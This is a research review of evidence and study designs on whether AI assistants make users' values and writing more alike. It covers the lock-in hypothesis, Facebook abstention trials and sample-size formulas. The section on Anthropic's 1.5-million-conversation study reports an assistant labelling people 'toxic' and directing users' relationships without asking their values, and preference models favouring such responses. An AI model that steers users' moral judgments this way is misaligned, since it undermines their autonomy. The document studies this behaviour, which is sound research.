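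Letting models draw on search results made their outputs more varied, raising the estimated effective number across models from about 940 to about 1,600. The increase was larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results, which suggests that the added variety came from the sources. Surprisingly, larger models produced less varied outputs than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorize more and so return to the same material.

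They also compared the models' claims about topics tied to a particular country with the English Wikipedia and with the Wikipedia in that country's main language. In five of eight countries the models reflected the English version significantly more, and in none did they reflect the local version significantly more. All the prompts were in English, so this is little evidence of what people asking in other languages would read. For people who ask in English, it is evidence that the models' answers lean in the same direction, as well as covering a similarly narrow range.

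Variety has drawbacks as a measure. A source that adds errors becomes more varied, and Wright and colleagues note that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance. The comparison with search describes what many people would see collectively, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. The measure also ignores order and length. Two models could make the same claims about a job offer and receive the same score, even if one opened with the salary and the other with the partner.

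The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested frontier models on questions with many valid answers and found that they often gave answers from a small standard set. Both findings can be true, because models can become more varied each year and still use only a small part of the available range.

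### Is people's own writing becoming more alike?

If people adopt an assistant's wording, the differences between their texts should shrink. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined over 880,000 texts in three studies. For the part that followed writing over time, they used stories posted on Reddit, local news articles, and abstracts of computer science papers. They gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores month by month from January 2018. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it falls as texts become more alike.)

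| | Texts | Sudden drop when ChatGPT appeared | Trend turned downward or steepened afterwards | Detected AI use predicted later variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local news | 379,583 | Yes | Yes, barely significant | No |
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No | Yes | Yes |

The downward trend in all three is consistent with an effect of AI. But variance among the abstracts began falling before ChatGPT, so something else was already making them more alike.

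The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the others. Sourati and colleagues used a text detector to estimate the amount of AI-written text each month, then tested whether this improved predictions of variance in later months. For Reddit, the best-fitting delay was 20 months, although ChatGPT had been public for only about 24 of the 83 months in the data. They suggest that Reddit users adopted AI more slowly than computer scientists did. A simpler possible explanation is that a test of so many delays on so few months can fit chance patterns. For local news, the same test had so little data left over that it could hardly have found a relationship, so its negative result does not show that, as they propose, editors protected the news from homogenization.

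Variance across a website can also fall because some posts come entirely from a chatbot, even if every human contributor writes as before. A fall therefore does not necessarily mean that individual people write more alike.

The often-cited 21 to 50% reduction in variance comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues took 2,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase them. Most combinations of model, instruction and type of text reduced the variance significantly and within this range, which is equivalent to reducing the standard deviation by 11 to 29%, while leaving the meaning largely intact. Some did not. For example, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, their variance rose by 23%, though the increase was not statistically significant.

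The experiment shows that AI editing can make texts more uniform without changing what they are about. It fits the concern about homogenization better than the trends do, because the two versions differed only in the editing. But it measured the complexity of sentences and words, and people could argue for very different ways of life in prose of equal complexity.

### Could the sameness feed on itself?

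Developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If assistants influence people, later models will learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, reduces the variety of alternatives and can eventually lock a whole population into a false belief.

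Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of users trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user gathers their own noisy evidence. At every step, the AI combines the users' current beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own evidence. The users wrongly treat the report as independent, although it already contains what they believed a step earlier, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident. The AI then treats the increased confidence as new information and passes it back to everyone.

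Whether the loop takes over depends on a single product:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

If the product is 1 or less, the evidence people gather eventually outweighs the echo, and everyone reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes ever more certain of whatever its early errors favoured. With 100 users, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the product from 0.81 to 1.21, which is enough to stop the group from reaching the right answer.

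With a million users, even tiny weights would pass the threshold if they did not shrink as the group grew. Qiu and colleagues caution that they probably would shrink, since people may give less attention to a poll of five million strangers than to a conversation with five friends. The model also leaves out most of what could correct people's beliefs, such as checking facts elsewhere, and it assumes a quantity with a true value. No measurement could reveal the correct weight to give career over a relationship, so for values the relevant part of the result is the growing confidence and agreement, not the error.

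The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all run on GPT-4.1 Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their opinions, and then revised their views. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one extreme instead of in the middle, and this held across eight runs.

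The simulation shows that the loop can work through language as well as equations, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and all the agents shared the tendencies of one small model. The authority also read everyone's opinion in every round. Real models learn from their users much less directly, and months can pass between versions.

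Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas as the leaves and broader subjects nearer the root. They measured the diversity of a set of messages by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, from 0 for identical to 1 for unrelated. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

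Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. This happened at all three switches with enough data. The researchers argue that most other influences change smoothly and so would not produce a bend on those dates. But for one of the three switches, the bend was not significant on several other measures, and on one of those measures diversity appeared to rise.

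Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and several other factors. Diversity fell on all six measures after version changes, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07). They describe the evidence as "partially supporting" their hypothesis and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

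A change in who used the site and for what could also explain the result. People may have sent demanding tasks to GPT-4 and everything else to GPT-3.5, which would make the two sets of messages diverge without anyone's beliefs changing. The researchers mention this possibility but doubt it explains the large gap in moral and political concepts. Also, some "users" were programs that sent the same template repeatedly. The team removed 97,809 such conversations but may have missed some. Comparing users with themselves rules out an influx of new people as the cause, but the same people may still have turned to different tasks.

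New versions also differ from old ones in ways other than their training data. A version that refuses more political questions, or is better at programming, could change what people ask about from the day it is released. The trend would then bend just as the hypothesis predicts, even with no feedback through training. Follow-up questions also tend to repeat ideas from the previous reply, so if a new version gave narrower replies, its users' next messages would become narrower too. To distinguish these explanations from a change in belief, researchers would have to vary which model people receive and then ask them what they think.

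### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for more visible kinds of influence. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on three ways a conversation could work against the user. The conversation might give the user false beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand over to the assistant their moral judgments, or decisions and actions in which their values were at stake.

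Sharma and colleagues start from a similar idea of values, using Schwartz's definition, and consider a person disempowered if their judgments no longer reflect their own values. In some of the conversations they found, the assistant declared someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user. In others, people asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send the messages unchanged.

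Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgments was even rarer. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which include the job-and-partner question. Because so many people use assistants, even a rate well below one in a thousand would mean many conversations.

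Users did not seem to mind at the time. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than the average. A model trained to predict which responses people prefer also sometimes rated the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Training an assistant to please its users therefore may not remove this kind of influence. Sharma and colleagues allow for the more benign reading that some people genuinely want to defer.

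In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to those models. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or the same people may have started trusting the assistant with more personal matters.

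Despite its scale, the study has the same problem as tactic benchmarks, because it also judges one conversation at a time. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they made 1.5 million separate judgments. An answer that spends one extra sentence on career does not lead anyone to hand over a moral judgment, so a rater would correctly find nothing to report in it, or in a million more like it. The tool also grouped similar conversations and summarized what they had in common, which is a step toward a corpus audit, but it summarized the behaviour that the ratings were designed to find.

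The restriction also prevented the researchers from following anyone over time. They argue that repeated small instances of disempowerment compound, because people who act on distorted judgments end up in situations that reflect those judgments. The researchers could not confirm this from the conversations, because nothing links a person's transcript in March to their transcript in September. For the same reason, the study mostly measures potential for harm. The exceptions are cases where users later reported what had happened, including people who regretted sending messages the assistant had written and said "it wasn't me". People who never noticed a change in what they cared about would not have reported one.

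In an earlier study, Anthropic catalogued the values that Claude expressed in real conversations. This comes closer to measuring emphasis, because it could show, for example, whether answers appeal to achievement more often than to care for others. It would describe the values users were exposed to, but not whether they adopted them.

### Text can change without values, and values without text

The second part of the study by Sourati and colleagues shows how we could go wrong if we tried to answer that question by inferring people's values from their writing and checking whether those values change as AI use spreads. The researchers collected texts by people who had filled in psychological questionnaires or whose politics, age or gender they knew, and trained programs to predict these traits from the writing. Then they had language models polish the texts and ran the same programs again.

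The predictions became less accurate, and the errors were systematic. After a model polished the texts, the programs more often classified the writers as having strong moral concerns, as older and as less empathic. They also labelled more Republicans as Democrats, which was one of the largest shifts the researchers found. A researcher who tracked a population's values through its writing would have reported a move to the left and a rise in moral concern, even though the writers' views had not changed.

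Conversely, an audit of people's writing can miss a change in their attitudes. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, attitudes measured by survey moved toward the assistant's side even among participants who accepted none of its suggestions. An audit of what those participants wrote would have found no borrowed text.

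## Which studies of people could detect influence on a population?

To find out whether an assistant has changed people's values, researchers have to compare the values of people who used it with those of similar people who used it less, used another assistant or used none. A good comparison group is hard to find. Researchers can assign people at random, pay some users to stop, take advantage of how a developer releases a new version, or compare people who already use assistants to different degrees. The effects are probably small, so researchers need thousands of participants for any of these methods.

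### How many people does a study need?

Suppose that half of a group of volunteers use an assistant and the other half do not, and researchers compare the average value priorities of the two halves some months later. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each half needs this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 and the 0.84 mean the same as in the formula for transcripts, and the 2 accounts for the sampling error in both averages. An effect of 0.05 would move someone from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of the population, and detecting it takes about 6,300 people per group.

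Most of the variation in people's priorities exists before a study begins, so it helps to measure everyone at the start. If the first score has a correlation of r with the later one, it accounts for a share r² of the later variation, and researchers can subtract that share:

n with a baseline measure = n × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, they need only 36% as many people, or about 2,260 per group.

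| Effect to detect (d) | No baseline measure | Baseline correlation 0.6 | Baseline correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 250 | 140 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,000 | 2,260 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 25,100 | 14,100 |

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to achieve because it requires a reliable questionnaire and people whose priorities change little between surveys. It will usually fall as a study gets longer. Noise in the questionnaire also makes any effect look smaller, so with a reliability of 0.7, the number of people needed rises from 6,300 to about 9,000. If researchers test the four higher-order values separately and use a stricter significance level to account for the four tests, they need about 40% more people on top of that.

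Homogenization requires a different calculation because the averages may not move. If q is the standard deviation in one group divided by the standard deviation in the other, and scores follow a normal distribution, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln q)²

The formula uses logarithms because the sampling error of a logged standard deviation depends on the number of people and not on the questionnaire's scale. To detect a 5% fall in standard deviation (q = 0.95), researchers need about 3,000 people per group. They need more if very high or low scores are more common than in a normal distribution, because a few people with extreme scores can greatly change the measured spread. A baseline measure with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of people needed by about 41%, compared with 64% when the study compares averages.

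### Assigning people to different assistants

The most direct design is a months-long trial that randomly assigns people to an ordinary assistant, the same assistant with its tilt toward career removed, or no assistant. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the tilt. Comparing the first and third would measure the total effect of having an assistant, including any effect of replacing conversations with friends.

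A trial that compared only two commercial assistants would show which one influenced people more. If both leaned equally toward career, the trial would show no difference, even if both had a large effect. This could easily happen, because models from different developers share many of their errors.

A short trial can't distinguish an influence that levels off from one that keeps growing. In the accumulation model with a weekly push of 0.02, the effect after six weeks is 0.09 with 90% retention and 0.11 with 98% retention. After six months, the effects are 0.19 and 0.41. Researchers could also estimate retention directly by withdrawing the assistant from a random half of its users at the end of the trial and measuring how quickly the two halves diverge.

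People who do not follow their assignment weaken the comparison. Someone in the group without an assistant may still use one at work, and someone assigned to use one may lose interest. If the difference in actual use between the two groups is only a fraction c of what the researchers intended, the measured effect shrinks by the same fraction, and the number of people required is multiplied by 1/c². At c = 0.6, a study that needed 2,260 people per group needs about 6,300, which cancels the benefit of a good baseline measure.

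### Paying people to stop

Where most people already use an assistant, researchers can pay some of them to give it up. The largest precedents come from social media. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the US. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone spent some time away, the two groups had more similar experiences and less reason to give different answers to please the researchers.

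Over the next five weeks, the share of people using the platform on a given day was about 83% lower in the group that was still being paid. The researchers then surveyed both groups and matched them to public records of voting and campaign donations.

Staying off Facebook or Instagram had no significant effect on political polarization, views of the election's legitimacy, opinions of the candidates or turnout. It did reduce political participation, by 0.17 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.09 for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. People off Facebook knew less about recent news but may have become better at recognizing misinformation, and their combined knowledge score barely moved. A single score for personal minus social focus could hide offsetting changes in the same way.

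A trial of this size can detect very small effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, reported that people's emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations after six weeks off Facebook and by 0.041 after six weeks off Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, pooled several such trials and estimated a gain in well-being of 0.05.

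Even so, the political results do not rule out changes that could matter over time. The 95% interval for the effect of leaving Facebook on affective polarization, the hostility between supporters of the two parties, ran from almost no change to a fall of 0.062 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 a year since 1978. Five weeks off Facebook could therefore have reversed up to three years of that growth without producing a statistically significant result.

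Abstention studies are also least informative about the influence that lasts longest. Suppose that years of use have shifted someone's priorities by 0.4 standard deviations, and that 2% of the remaining shift fades each week without the assistant. After five weeks, the shift would have shrunk by only about 0.04 standard deviations. If 20% faded each week, it would have shrunk by about 0.27. A null result after a few weeks can therefore mean either that the assistant had no influence or that its influence hardly fades.

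People who accept payment to leave a platform are not typical of its users. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to one such study, and about one in 530 were in the main analysis. That group was more liberal and more interested in civic content than other users. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to correct for such differences, but the estimates still apply only to people willing to leave for the sum offered. In a similar study of AI assistants, the people who depend on them most might refuse the payment.

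The results also depend on what people use instead. People who gave up Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, equal to about 26% of the time the control group spent on Facebook. Among people who gave up Instagram, the corresponding figure was 57%. If people who gave up one assistant switched to another with the same lean, the study would find little change in their values, however much the lean had influenced them.

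### What did the null results of 2020 establish?

Meta and academic researchers ran the abstention study as part of a larger collaboration, in which they also changed what was shown to people who kept using the platforms.

| Change | People | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook; 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | None significant on polarization, legitimacy or candidates |
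| Political advertisements removed | 36,906 on Facebook; 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | None detectable |
| Newest posts first, instead of the platform's ranking | More than 20,000 on Facebook; a similar number on Instagram | Three months | None significant on polarization |
| Posts from politically like-minded sources cut by a third | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | None measurable on eight attitudes |

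The advertising result comes from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). The experiment that showed the newest posts first comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), and its sample sizes are as reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. Another experiment removed reshared posts for three months. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that this had no significant effect on polarization either.

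*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to a study of emphasis, because the experiment changed the mix of what people saw without adding arguments. It reduced posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2% of the posts people saw. Seven of the eight attitude measures moved by 0.03 standard deviations or less, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight.

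Their baseline data made the study much more sensitive. They report that it could detect an effect of 0.019 on affective polarization. Without baseline measures, a comparison of two equal groups from a sample of 23,377 could detect only effects of about 0.037 or larger at the usual 80% power. Baseline measures with a combined correlation of about 0.85 with the outcome would account for the gap, so the correlation of 0.8 used in the calculations above is attainable for at least some attitudes.

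Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had not changed. They suggested that the changes might have been too brief, the platforms might have been around for too long, or people might have had too many other sources of information. Nyhan and colleagues add that political content was only a small part of what people saw. For ethical reasons, they reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it, and the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects. Anyone who tested an assistant with its tilt removed would face the same choice between reducing an influence and increasing it.

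A separate dispute concerns what the feed experiment compared. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The control group saw the ordinary ranked feed, so the ranking of its posts changed during the study. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the feed that showed the newest posts first. Using other data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during an overlapping period.

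If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the study, the ordinary ranking would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, roughly half the reported difference. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the changes did not cover the whole study and the two teams measured trustworthiness differently. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case they reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for the feeds as they were in those months, but it could not show how the newest-first feed compares with the ranking Facebook used at other times.

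Meta had announced that it was changing the ranking, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers did not discuss the change widely, according to Courthouse News. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could change its algorithm to improve its image if it knew researchers were studying it, and they call for consistent disclosure of major changes. A developer that updated an assistant during a trial would create the same problem, whatever its reason.

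Another objection is that people who left Facebook still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who used it. Allcott and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that removing many people at once could have broader effects on how people get information and what news outlets cover. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the experiments could not change the platforms' history or their effect on the people who produce content, and that headlines clearing Facebook of harming politics were therefore unjustified.

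This objection limits what we can conclude from the null results, but it is not evidence of a large effect. Someone who thinks that social media changed politics through journalists and politicians still needs other evidence. The experiments rule out large, rapid effects on the attitudes of individual adults who had already used the platforms for years. They provide little evidence about slow effects, effects on new users, or changes that reach everyone together, and diffuse value influence could take any of these forms.

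### Giving a new version to some users first

A developer can release a new version of an assistant to a random group of users before the rest and survey both groups. The developer doesn't have to pay anyone to change their habits, and can reach far more people than academics can recruit. Qiu and colleagues looked for changes in conversations on the dates when a website switched models, but they had no comparison group still using the old version, which a randomized release would provide.

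The result would measure only the difference between two versions, so if both put career first to the same degree, a shift that both caused would cancel out. Successive versions may also differ only slightly, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 14,100 people per version who answer both surveys, even with a good baseline measure. Unless the developer agrees to keep a random group on the old version for longer, the comparison ends when everyone receives the new one, often before an effect has had time to build up.

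Some releases reach one country or one group of customers before another without any random assignment. Researchers can then compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (change where the release came early) − (change where it came later)

If personal focus rises by 0.06 standard deviations in the early countries and by 0.04 in the later ones over the same months, the estimated effect is 0.02. This is correct only if both sets of countries would have changed equally without the release. A recession that began in the early countries could produce the same 0.02, because unemployment also affects what people say they value. Researchers can check whether the two sets were changing equally before the release, but they can't verify that the two sets would have continued to do so without it.

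### Assigning whole schools, workplaces or towns

A study that randomly assigns individuals can miss spillover. If one partner uses an assistant and repeats its advice to the other, the other partner's priorities may shift too. When that second partner is in the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the study underestimates the assistant's effect on both partners.

*Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 experiment in which researchers randomized messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote and matched 6 million of them to voting records. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. By comparing friends of people who had received the message with friends of people who had not, the researchers estimated that it indirectly led another 280,000 to vote. The indirect effect was limited to close friends, who probably also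 knew each other offline.

A study of assistants could follow the same plan by randomly assigning individuals and then surveying their partners and close friends as well. To measure what happens when a whole community has access, researchers would have to assign entire schools, workplaces or towns. People in one workplace resemble each other to begin with, so 50 colleagues provide less information than 50 strangers. The required number of people rises by a factor called the design effect:

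design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people measured in each group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between groups. With 50 people per workplace and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. To detect d = 0.05, researchers would need about 12,400 people in 249 workplaces on each side. If a baseline measure correlates 0.8 with the outcome, and removes variation between workplaces as effectively as variation within them, they would need about 4,500 people in 90 workplaces per side.

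Surveying more people in each town helps less and less. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.02, even surveying a whole town provides no more information than surveying 1/0.02 = 50 independent people. Without a baseline measure, a study would therefore need at least 126 towns in each group, however many residents it surveyed.

Researchers can separate spillover from direct influence by assigning people in two steps. In some workplaces nobody receives an assistant, and in others a random half of the staff do. Comparing the staff without an assistant in the second group of workplaces with the staff in the first measures spillover, because they differ only in whether their colleagues have one. If spillover is half as large as the direct effect, detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting the direct effect. Groups are also hard to keep separate, since students use assistants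 at home and towns share newspapers and websites.

### Following people who choose for themselves

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly and can link their answers to records of how much each person uses an assistant. The survey can run for years, show whether changes persist, and include people who would never join a trial. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that paired analyses of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users about their emotional well-being. Researchers could ask about value priorities in the same way.

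The weakness of a panel is that people choose how much to use an assistant, and their reasons may also change their values. Someone who has just started a demanding job may use an assistant more and come to care more about career, without the assistant causing the change. An effect of 0.05 between two equal halves of a sample corresponds to a correlation of only 0.025. If starting a demanding job correlates 0.15 with use and 0.20 with a later shift toward career, it produces a spurious correlation of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, which is larger than the 0.025 researchers are looking for. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

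Panel studies, which follow the same people over time, can control for stable differences between people, but not for events such as a new job that change both AI use and values. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that panel data from 2016 showed no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions, while experiments gave stronger causal evidence but mixed results. Panel studies are better suited to showing how values change across a population and to suggesting which groups to include in a trial.

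Linking records also raises questions of consent. Conversations with an assistant can reveal a person's health, sexuality or plans to leave a partner, along with details about that partner, who has not consented. Researchers can reduce intrusion by having the developer calculate a few numbers per person, such as how many conversations concerned relationships, and share only those. But they could not then check how the developer had classified the conversations, so an independent auditor might need limited access to a sample.

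Fewer people agree when researchers ask for more data. In the 2020 abstention study, 5,691 of the 19,857 Facebook users let the researchers track which apps and websites they visited, for an additional payment. If that subgroup was split in the same proportions as the full sample, the smallest effect researchers could detect in it without baseline measures would be about 0.08, compared with about 0.045 in the full sample. People who allow tracking may also care less about privacy or need money more than those who refuse.

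The Facebook project also provides a model for protecting participants. Nyhan and colleagues obtained informed consent and let people withdraw their data until February 2023, when the researchers separated the survey answers from identifying information. They had a rule for ending the intervention early if it changed people's welfare much more than expected. The academics published their analysis plan in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. Consent is harder to obtain in a school or workplace trial because students and employees can decline a survey but can't easily avoid classmates or colleagues who use an assistant. Employees may also feel unable to refuse an employer's request.

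### What could distort the measurements?

Value questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Participants know they are in a study and may answer as they think the researchers want. Records of what people do, such as donations or overtime hours, avoid this problem but do not measure values directly. For example, someone may work more overtime because their rent has risen.

The assistant could also change how people understand the questions. If months of advice led someone to count close friendships as a kind of success, they might agree more strongly that success matters without caring any more about their career. Researchers could detect this by interviewing a small part of each group and asking people to explain their answers.

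Questionnaires also work differently across cultures, and even the PVQ-RR measures a few of the nineteen values unreliably in some groups. The problem is smaller for a trial within one country, because both groups answer the same translation, but it becomes serious when researchers compare effects between countries. A larger shift in Brazil than in Japan might reflect more influence, or only that Brazilians are more willing to use the ends of the scale.

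Dropout can bias a study's results when it differs between groups. In the 2020 study of Facebook abstention, 91% of the group paid to stay off for six weeks completed the main follow-up survey, compared with 89% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues judged that dropout was unlikely to have biased their results much. But if the extra two percentage points who left the control group had scores one standard deviation below average, the average among those who stayed would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations. That is almost half of an effect of 0.05, and it would happen without any change in anybody's values.

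Answers written by AI could make an effect appear where none exists. If participants with an assistant ask it to complete the survey for them, researchers will measure the assistant's apparent values. Suppose this happens in 5% of surveys in the assistant group and none in the comparison group, and the assistant's answers lie one standard deviation toward personal focus. The two averages will differ by 0.05 standard deviations, the effect the study was designed to detect. If a model instead completes 10% of surveys with answers that all match the group's average, the standard deviation will fall by about 5%, which would look like homogenization.

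A multiple-choice survey produces no prose for a detector to examine, so researchers would have to prevent the problem in advance. They could interview at least a random sample of each group in person and compare those answers with the online ones.

People who have never used an assistant are becoming harder to find as developers add assistants to search engines, phones and office software. Those who still avoid them may differ from everyone else in age, work or outlook. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users, but this measures only the effect of the additional use and misses any influence the lightest users have already received, directly or through other people. There is a case for surveying people's value priorities before assistants reach a new school or region, even when no trial is ready, because researchers can't reconstruct that data later.

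Developers may also withdraw a model before a study ends. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version running, which gives a clear result, but the model may be obsolete by the time the study is published. Or they can allow updates and study the effect of the product as people receive it, but then no one will know which version caused the change. In both cases, researchers could send the assistant the same set of questions every week and record what its answers emphasize, so that they have evidence of any change like the one to Facebook's feed, even if the developer did not announce it.

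### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A language model can simulate thousands of users in an afternoon, without payments, dropout or privacy risks. In principle, researchers could give the same simulated person two different assistants, which is impossible with a real person. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the simulated person does not stay the same across the two conditions.

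A model playing a user starts with a brief description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and infers everything else from the conversation. It may play an ambitious man if the assistant dwells on salary and promotion, or a family-minded one if the assistant dwells on his partner. If these two simulated users then give different answers about their values, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the assistant's influence and how much from the model having played two different characters. Lin and colleagues therefore say that researchers should treat such experiments as observational studies, like a panel of people who choose their own assistants.

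They test for the problem by asking about things the assistant could not have changed, which statisticians call negative controls. Suppose that 30% of simulated users say they have children after talking to one assistant, and 45% do after talking to the other. No conversation can give someone children, so the two groups must be different people. The researchers measure the gap as half the sum of the differences in each answer's share:

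½ × (|0.30 − 0.45| + |0.70 − 0.55|) = 0.15

The result is 0 when the groups match and 1 when they have no answers in common.

The team tested six models on survey questions and on conversations in which an assistant recommended or criticized a book or film. For most models, they simulated 100 people 30 times in each condition. Negative controls such as race and political party often differed between conditions. Adding standard demographic details, including income and education, sometimes made these differences worse. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic often reduced them, and the estimated effect changed over the first few rounds of additions, then settled. The initial estimates had therefore depended partly on differences between the people simulated in each condition.

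Value priorities would be an especially difficult outcome. Researchers can hold a person's religion or marital status constant by writing it into the description, but writing in the person's priorities would give the model the answer they wanted it to produce.

Simulated populations of people have a further problem. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. They assigned each character a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The characters held almost 4,000 conversations about subjects such as retirement age and remote work, and kept summaries of earlier conversations as memory. Another model judged the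 values the characters expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations (strict test) | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted afterwards (strict test) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Moderate on both scales: 19.8% as assigned, and at the end | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented: 10.3% as assigned, and at the end | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

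Few of the simulated people changed much during their conversations, but the population ended up far from the one the researchers had specified. Most of the distortion was present from the start, because many of the simulated people never expressed the values assigned to them. A study that checked only whether each one stayed consistent would have found a stable society and missed the disappearance of moderate people.

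These percentages depend on a model's judgment of what values a conversation expresses, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate. The way they described the characters also caused part of the failure. When they removed demographic details from a smaller sample and specified only the values, GPT-4o passed the strict test 71% of the time, so almost three characters in ten still did not express the values they had been given. Errors of this size would hide a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in the average or a 5% fall in spread.

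Simulated users can still help researchers prepare a human study, by showing which kinds of question draw the most lopsided answers from an assistant, or whether an altered version of the assistant gives the partner as much space as the job. A study of people is then needed to show whether the lopsided answers have any effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's behaviour to a change in its users, developers could test for that pattern automatically.

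### Matching designs to questions

The sample sizes assume an effect of 0.05 and a baseline measure with a correlation of 0.8, before any allowance for dropout.

| Design | Question it can answer | People needed | What most easily defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months-long trial of different assistants or none | Does an assistant, or its tilt, change its users' values, and does the change grow? | 2,260 per group | People use other assistants; the developer replaces the model |
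| Paid abstention | How far do values move when people stop for some weeks? | 3,300 per group if use falls by 83% | Influence that fades slowly; switching to a similar assistant |
| Randomized release of a new version | Does the new version move people differently from the old one? | 2,260 per version | A tilt that both versions share; a short comparison period |
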